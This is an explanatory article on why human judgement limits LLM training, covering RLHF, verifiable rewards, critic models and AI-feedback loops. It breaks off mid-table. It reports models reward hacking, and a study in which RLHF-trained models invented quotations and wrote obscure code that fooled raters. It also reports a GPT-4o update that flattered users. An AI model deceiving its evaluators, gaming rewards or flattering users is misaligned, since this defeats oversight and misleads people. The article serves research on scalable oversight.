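# The limits of human supervision in training language models, and self-improvement through AI feedback

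## Why human judgement limits the training of language models

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. This phase, called pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge and skills, but predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. In a second phase, called post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

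Post-training relies on supervision, meaning any signal that marks some outputs as better or more correct than others. People have supplied most of it so far. Models now produce far more work than people can read, and some of it is too hard for most people to check, so developers increasingly use models to supply the signal. Whether this can keep working as models grow more capable depends partly on what limits the supply of human judgement. Knowing where people take part in training helps identify those limits.

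### Where people enter the training

The simplest kind of post-training is imitation. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to produce similar ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors who passed a screening test, and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Each example takes somebody time to write. Imitation also gives the model no direct way to learn that an answer nobody wrote would have been better.

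People can usually pick the better of two answers faster than they can write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of that. In OpenAI's version, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

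The reward model learns by reducing a loss, which is −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) for a prompt x where the contractor preferred answer a to answer b. Here r is the reward, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two rewards therefore determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of one means a 73% chance that the person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this last stage, so the contractors' earlier rankings shaped the scores of answers that no contractor saw.

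The method worked well. Contractors preferred the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But the reward used in training is an imperfect prediction of judgements on which people themselves sometimes disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a reward model predicted the preferences of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time.

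This allows reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes whatever scores well more common. If the reward model overrates long or confident answers, those become more common too. To counter this, OpenAI added a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the version trained only by imitation. The penalty limits the drift but does not correct the reward model's errors.

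Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training openly available models, gave this approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the objective of RLHF and puts a verification function in the reward model's place. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, show what this looks like at scale. Their model, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, attempts each question 16 times. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. (A further reward goes to outputs in the required format.)

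The algorithm then compares the 16 attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 of these steps.

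Nobody had to grade those attempts, but people had already written the problems, the reference answers and many of the tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct, whereas a final number can be compared with the reference answer. For the model it released, annotators rewrote some of the machine's reasoning in a more natural style and checked further rewrites that a model produced from those examples. DeepSeek went back to reward models for general requests such as creative writing. Guo and colleagues used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

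Programs that check outputs are harder to fool than reward models, but they can still be fooled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) collects the known weaknesses. Incomplete tests accept code that does not do its job. Language models prompted or trained to judge outputs have rewarded responses containing only punctuation or a generic opening line. Checkers also reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, which mostly slows learning. Accepting wrong answers generally does more harm, because training can reinforce whatever kind of wrong answer gets through, and performance then stalls or collapses.

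### Volume, difficulty and missing answers

Human supervision has three limits, which are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Volume is the easiest limit to quantify. For example, a training step with 128 problems and 8 attempts at each produces 1,024 outputs. If a person needs ten minutes to check each output, the step requires about 171 hours of human work, or more than four working weeks. The DeepSeek run had smaller steps, with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, but over 10,400 steps it still produced about 5.3 million outputs. Checking them at the same rate would keep roughly 440 people busy full time for a year. The ten-minute figure assumes work that someone has to read, such as a legal memo or a long program, since comparing a final number with an answer key takes only seconds.

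Expert readers are also expensive. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys who teach and grade models. At that rate, the illustrative training step would cost about $68,000. Still, volume alone is a manageable problem, because a reward model already eases it, and so would any automatic scorer that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

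Human judgement also fails when a task is so difficult that even a careful rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Hiring more raters of the same skill helps little. Suppose a rater accepts every right answer but has a false positive rate of 30%, meaning that the rater also accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the model solves 80% of easy problems, the rater approves 80 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every hundred. If the model solves only 20% of hard problems, the rater approves 20 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so more than half of the reward goes to wrong answers. The false positive rate also rises during training, because training favours wrong answers that the rater finds convincing. Experiments with human raters have measured this effect. A reward model trained on the rater's choices scores outputs faster but reproduces the rater's mistakes.

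The third limit is that for some tasks nobody has the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict established independently of the model in training. A better expert or an answer key would settle a problem that is only difficult, but an unsolved research question has no answer key. Much ordinary work has none either, because there are many good ways to write an advertisement or a financial analysis and no objective test for them.

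AI companies have responded by paying people to write the tests. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer it calls Katya, who had lost work to ChatGPT and took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. On her first project, several hundred people made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. One such task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Such a list can be used to score many later answers automatically, but it only approximates the ground truth. A model can meet every criterion and still fail in a way the list's author did not think of.

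Even where answers exist, they may be faulty. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on training data companies, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks with tests, after a spot check of 138 problems found substantive defects in 59.4% of them. SWE-bench Verified was used to measure models, but RLVR uses the same kind of task and test as supervision, and a faulty test would then reward the wrong repairs.

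Companies that face these limits have so far bought more human judgement, not less. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. According to 虎嗅, demand has moved from labels towards tasks, simulated environments and verifiers, meaning anything that determines whether an output is correct. An expert can cover more outputs in an hour by working on a checklist or test that will score thousands of them than by judging them one at a time. This helps with volume but much less with difficulty, because the expert still has to know what a correct output looks like.

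### The self-improvement loop

A more radical response is to let models do the judging. In the basic self-improvement loop, a model generates outputs, the same model or another one scores them, and the scores are used to update the model that generated them. The next round starts with the updated model. Mechanically, this differs little from RLVR and could use the same comparison among 16 attempts, but the scores come from a model instead of an answer key.

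*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an iterative process that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, with each round building on the results of earlier ones. A separate teacher model, a reward model or a program that checks answers may take part, provided the loop runs automatically once it has started. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this repeated improvement from recursive self-improvement, in which the process that produces the improvements also gets better.

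Advocates hope the loop will bring several benefits, which correspond fairly closely to the limits above. Labels become cheaper, because running a model costs less than paying an expert. The judge may improve along with the model and become better able to check harder outputs, whereas a human rater stays about as skilled as before. The most ambitious hope is for training signals beyond human skill. Yang, Xerri and colleagues ask whether a model that learns from people can ever truly surpass them if people can only reward what they recognise as good.

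RLVR already gives part of an answer, because it lets a model find solutions that its trainers could not have found, as long as its success can be checked reliably. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex the task is for humans. That prediction depends on having such a verifier. They also report that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and they call large-scale reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge.

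The hope that the judge will improve is the weakest of the three. It assumes that a model that gets better at producing answers also gets better at checking them, and Yang, Fu and colleagues cite work in which the two skills diverge. When the generator and the judge are the same model, or learn from each other, they can also end up making the same errors, and the reward then rises while nothing inside the loop reveals the problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues report that closed-loop experiments so far have improved on the starting model and then levelled off below what training with correct answers achieves.

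### A ladder from human labels to autonomous loops

Since "self-improvement" covers so many arrangements, it matters which parts of the training still depend on people. Yang, Fu and colleagues sort them on a ladder with five levels:

- L0, per-instance human supervision: people supply an answer, a preference or a judgement for each training example.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation: human criteria go into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model, a list of criteria or a model acting as judge, which then scores many outputs.
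- L2, reward beyond human evaluation: the reward comes mainly from other evidence, such as the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, an existing reference text or the result of running a program. The tasks and environments still come largely from outside the loop.
- L3, experience beyond human design: the training process also generates, finds or selects its own tasks and environments, within goals and constraints that people set.
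- L4, autonomous co-evolution: feedback, tasks and model adapt together in a lasting loop, while people look after intent, safety constraints and independent oversight.

The levels describe sources of supervision, and one training pipeline can draw on several. RLHF spans L0 and L1, with the contractors' rankings at L0 and the reward model at L1. RLVR with human answer keys counts as L0, even though a program does all the scoring, because people must supply a key for every new problem. Yang and colleagues say that the ladder does not measure capability, reliability or alignment, so a higher level is not necessarily better. For example, a sound answer key at L0 makes a more trustworthy reward than a reward model at L1.

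They also insist that human intent still shapes training as systems become more autonomous, through the goals, the starting data, the tools and environments, and the occasional independent audit. None of the systems they survey improves itself entirely without human input, since each relies on something that people fixed in advance, such as the rules of a game or the software that executes the code.

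Most attempts to get past the limits of human judgement can be placed on this ladder. Raters approving wrong answers is a problem at L0, and it carries over to L1 when a reward model learns from their choices. Ratings that a model writes according to human principles also belong at L1. Self-rewarding models, which score their own outputs, are on the boundary between L1 and L2. Training on a majority vote among a model's own answers is L2, and so is training on proofs checked by a program. These two methods have little else in common, because the vote comes from the model being trained, while the program's check is independent of it. DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a model grades proofs written in ordinary language, stays at L1 because its standard of rigour comes from people. R-Zero, in which one model sets problems for another to solve, moves towards L3.

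Some research tries to address the difficulty of judging outputs directly, by keeping a limited supervisor useful rather than moving to a higher level. In debate and critique, models point out flaws or argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can reach a sound verdict. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels to simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. By contrast, using AI systems to carry out AI development moves towards L4, where people would mainly set goals and audit results. Auditors would read far less than today's raters do, which would solve the problem of volume, but they would still have to recognise bad results.

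## Human raters misled by the models they helped to train

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers asked people to judge outputs that a model produced before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. People approved more of the outputs produced after RLHF, although hardly any more of them were correct. Other researchers have since found faults in part of the experiment.

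### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True correctness, which is what the developers want, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human rating is a person's verdict, reached in limited time. The training proxy is the automatic score that the algorithm optimizes, which in standard RLHF comes from the reward model.

Suppose raters tend to believe answers that include a quotation. The reward model will then give such answers high scores, and training will produce more quotations, whether or not they are genuine. Human ratings will rise along with the reward model's scores, because the raters share its bias, while correctness may not change at all. Cruder reward hacking is easier to notice, as when an earlier summarising model trained on a word-overlap score wrote barely readable text. Spot checks are much less useful when the person doing them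 is prone to the same mistake as the reward model.

### What the raters did

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem (34 on average). Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

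The researchers trained on QuALITY twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For APPS, the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

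For each dataset, raters judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had produced them. On QuALITY, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. On APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Training run | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
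| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Raters' false positive rate rose by as much as 24.1 points on QuALITY and by 18.3 points on APPS. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters were less accurate than chance.

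The wrong answers had become harder to catch. On QuALITY, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. When arguing for a wrong answer about open-access journals, it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater mentioned the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes started by defending one choice and ended by defending the other.

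Wrong programs now often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. The code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately) and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their tests. One program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could easily find its error because the layout was clear.

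Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had detected with near-perfect accuracy a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

### How much depends on the set-up

Raters had three minutes for each QuALITY question, but most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read the passage, so raters could only search it for relevant lines. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. More time would probably have reduced their errors on both versions of the model, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so it is unclear whether the difference between the versions would have shrunk. Laziness does not explain the difference, since raters used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs after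 RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

Pay probably matters less, because the scheme was the same for both versions of the model and so cannot by itself explain why raters did worse on the second. It did encourage overconfidence. When judging programs, a fully confident rater earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while choosing "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thought the odds were even could expect $5 from a confident verdict.

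When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from the gap between proxy rewards and true correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the QuALITY experiments and found that the reward models were given less information than a reader of the original paper would guess. They received the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but had no way to check it. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training so severely that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. A model trained this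 way can still learn to write plausible arguments, even though it cannot learn to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original run. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model learned little beyond random guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the task-specific version.

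The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In that version, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters cannot check a long document in limited time. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model, but a weaker defence of truncating it for the model in training, since developers would not normally ask a model about a story while hiding most of it. The QuALITY result therefore applies mainly to cases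 where the model cannot find the right answer and the supervisor cannot tell. The APPS result is more informative, but it comes from ten students, a deliberately simple proxy and a model that is tiny by 2026 standards. Nine of the ten students did worse after RLHF, a result that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The critics do not dispute the general risk. They say that commercial models have already learned to mislead people, though from training on users' reactions rather than paid annotators' ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related failure, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

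### Experts checking newer models

More recent studies have used better-qualified raters, who also miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI agents. The specialists had proposed the research questions, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in four fifths of these. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly.

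The specialists did much better as auditors. In later rounds, AI agents submitted evidence whenever they disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the claims again, but the result suggests that experts can judge evidence well even when they struggle to find it.

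Raters may notice an error and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge that scores teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the judge's output and objected to 10% of its correct scores, but they rarely changed their own ratings as a result. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and the six models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication. An AI assistant may therefore be least useful for the errors that people find hardest.

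These studies show that checking is difficult, but they do not compare the same model before and after RLHF, so they cannot show that training made checking harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some informal evidence on that point. It speculates that current models have a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, sometimes at the expense of other objectives, but it does not attribute this to a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. The tendency is roughly what one would expect if training rewarded whatever looked good to a grader.

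### Helping raters with written critiques

The main response to these results is to help raters rather than replace them. The simplest method gives the rater a written list of possible flaws in the output. Some more complex proposals have models criticise one another's critiques or argue opposing sides.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Raters then looked for flaws in the summaries with no time limit, and found about 50% more when they had eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone.

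The raters might have been accepting bad criticism, so the researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The share of their critiques that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed, from 73% alone to 71% with help. Assistance therefore improved the checking, but raters who had it still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

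A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes detect that an answer was bad but not explain what was wrong. The researchers saw no clear sign that this gap between detection and explanation narrowed in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its model, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to comment on specific parts of an answer. A rater who cannot find a bug may not be able to tell whether a critique has found one, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The same contractors then compared critiques of that code, already knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

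CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example, five times the limit in the APPS experiment, so a short deadline cannot be the whole reason why people miss bugs. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring errors, the paper gives a figure of 63%. (OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the same 63% as a comparison between CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, so it is not clear which is meant.)

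The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The two groups are not quite comparable, since the first contains only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, although picking out suspicious answers is itself useful.

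CriticGPT also reports nonexistent bugs more often than people do. Contractors who worked with it removed many of its comments. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented problems than the model's own. According to OpenAI, a second contractor preferred the assisted critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

But McAleese and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the assisted ratings would write better code, which is the purpose of the ratings. They acknowledge that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings, which a model could then learn to exploit during training.

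CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's later reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs. Programmers at the company change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which suggests that it is useful but does not measure how many bugs it misses. Its developers let it miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. For checks used in training, they prefer to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms. They also regard over-reliance as a serious risk, since a team may take a clean review as a guarantee.

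### Is there a floor under the errors?

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) argues that learning from people has an error floor that larger models and more data cannot remove. It treats human supervision as a channel in which each input X has a correct verdict Y\* and a person provides a signal S, such as a label or a preference. The model learns only from X and S, so it cannot recover anything about Y\* that the signal leaves out.

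The main theorem compares a model's average error against the correct verdicts with its average error against the human signal. It rests on three assumptions, along with some technical conditions:

- All the information about Y\* that is available in training comes through the human signal.
- With enough data, training finds a model that fits the human signal as well as possible.
- Every model that fits the human signal best has a true error at least γ above the lowest achievable, where γ is greater than zero.

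It follows that the trained model's true error stays at least γ above the lowest achievable error, however much data it gets. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If every model that training could produce is at least γ worse than the best one, then so is the model it produces. The important question is therefore when that assumption holds.

Not every kind of human error permanently limits a model's accuracy. As an illustration, Rodriguez Dominguez writes the human signal as S = Y\* + ε + b(X) + (q(Y\*) − Y\*), where ε is random noise that averages zero, b is a systematic preference, and q(Y\*) is the part of the correct verdict that people manage to express. With squared error and unlimited data, the best prediction is the average signal for each input, which is q(Y\*) + b(X). The noise averages out, leaving an error of b(X) + q(Y\*) −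 Y\*. Random carelessness therefore creates no permanent floor on the model's error, even though the paper lists noise as a component of that floor. A model trained on enough noisy labels can become more accurate than the people who wrote them, but mistakes that raters share do not average out.

The theorem about RLHF is wrong as stated. It holds that if human bias varies at all between possible models, then choosing the model that people rate highest must lose some true value. Suppose model A has a true value of 1, model B has a true value of 0, and raters overrate A by 0.5. The bias varies, but raters still choose A, the better model. True value is lost only if the bias in favour of a worse model is larger than the difference in true value.

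The experiments do not establish a floor either. On real preference data, reward models trained only on human labels picked the preferred answer between 39.9% and 44.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The largest model improved from 34.9% to 45.7% as the training data grew from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs, so it had not obviously reached a limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 69.6% with human supervision alone to 100% with an "auxiliary channel" that consisted of the answer key.

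Correcting an error that raters share still requires information from a source other than the raters. Rodriguez Dominguez expects running code or looking up documents to provide it. On this account, signals from another model mostly reduce noise and may leave shared distortions in place.

That is too pessimistic about critiques, because the theory accounts for information but not for the effort of using it. The contractors who missed bugs after 50 minutes had the faulty code, and the QuALITY raters had the whole passage. A critic can point raters to the right line, and they can often confirm the flaw themselves. If they cannot, the critique is just another opinion, from a model that learned largely from human writing and ratings.

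## Replacing human ratings with a model's ratings

A critic model helps a person who still decides how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes that decision. Developers can keep this judge fixed while another model trains on its ratings, or they can keep training it too. A fixed judge keeps its blind spots, and the model in training may learn to exploit them. Further training might remove the judge's blind spots but might also create new ones, because nobody checks its ratings.

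### Written principles instead of labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label any answer as harmful. They guided it with 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution. An earlier assistant from their company, Anthropic, had learned from crowdworkers who favoured refusals, and it often gave canned replies to sensitive questions. The researchers wanted the new one to refuse harmful requests and explain why.

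The researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then told it to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each guided by a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

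The critiques were often wrong or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised an answer without criticising it first. The improvement seems to have depended more on the instruction to remove harmful content than on the accuracy of the critiques.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received them as options A and B, together with a principle. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The probabilities that the feedback model assigned to A and B became the training label, so a 60–40 judgement was recorded as 60–40. This worked much better than recording only the preferred answer. When the feedback model reasoned step by step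 before choosing, its probabilities were nearly 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

From there the method was the same as RLHF, with a reward model trained on the comparisons. A model supplied all 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, while people supplied all 135,296 about helpfulness, and a single reward model learned from both. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful requests. (A model wrote the other 140,335.)

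The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing human labellers, because the instructions had also changed. Anthropic had originally asked labellers simply for the less harmful answer, which favoured refusals. In the final test, it told crowdworkers to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections. The assistant trained on human labels had therefore learned an outdated standard. This is also a practical argument for the method, since Anthropic could change a principle by rewriting a sentence, whereas updating the human feedback would have required new labels.

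The reward model still had weaknesses that training could exploit. After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues also warn that AI supervision of more powerful systems will work only if the supervisor keeps pace in ability and stays aligned with human goals. Reducing the need for human feedback could also mean fewer people observe a model's behaviour before release.

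### AI raters compared with human raters

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback. They trained a small Google model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, on three tasks. For each task, they trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the larger model compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. Human evaluators then assessed the trained models.

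| Human evaluators' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Rated its replies harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference. On harmlessness, AI feedback did significantly better (the starting model scored 64%). Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

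On summaries, the large model's choices matched human preferences 78.0% of the time. An earlier study estimated that people agreed with one another on 73–77% of such comparisons. But the model's test included only summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, so it was probably easier.

Agreement with human raters fell to 62.7% when PaLM 2 Extra-Small did the labelling. Evaluators still preferred summaries from a model trained on those labels to the starting model's summaries 68% of the time. Labels that differ from people's on more than a third of comparisons can therefore be useful for training, presumably because many of the errors average out.

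A fixed reward model also has a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. It learns from answers that the starting model wrote, and it becomes less reliable as training produces answers unlike those. Their alternative replaces the reward model with a language model judge, which rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a 70% chance to an 8 and a 30% chance to a 6, the score is 7.4, which the researchers then rescale. In 60% of comparisons, evaluators preferred this method's summaries to those produced using a reward model based on the same small judge.

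For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training. Evaluators preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time. The judge did not change during training, but such a judge can still help a model with the same abilities if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them.

Ordinary people could judge the results of these tasks. The experiment therefore shows that AI ratings can relieve the problem of volume, but not that an AI judge can rate work too difficult for people. Lee and colleagues still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

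### A judge that trains along with the model

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, start from the premise that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. They argue that human preferences may limit a reward model to human performance, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model trains. The premise is too strong for tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, as RLVR shows, but it is more plausible for open-ended work, where a judge has to understand an answer to rate it.

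The researchers, from Meta and New York University, therefore used one model both to answer requests and to judge the answers. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 example judgements, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model had written these judgements, but the researchers kept only those whose scores matched human rankings.

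The loop then runs as follows:

1. A separate model, which stays fixed, writes a new prompt in the style of the human examples.
2. The model in training writes four responses.
3. The same model scores each response three times out of 5, and the researchers average the scores. The instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
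5. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the model, and the next round begins with the new version.

DPO learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as the reward model in RLHF, −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the preferred response to prompt x and b is the rejected one. But it defines the reward of a response y as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

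Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a copy frozen at the start of the round. A response's reward is positive if training has made it more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. At first the two models are identical, so both rewards are zero. Training reduces the loss by making response a more likely relative to response b.

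The constant β controls how far the model moves from the copy. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1, so a reward gap of one requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability are enough to produce this, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each response has 200 tokens, the model can raise the probability of each token in response a by about 2.5% and lower that of each token in response b by about the same proportion.

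| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with people | Mean response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
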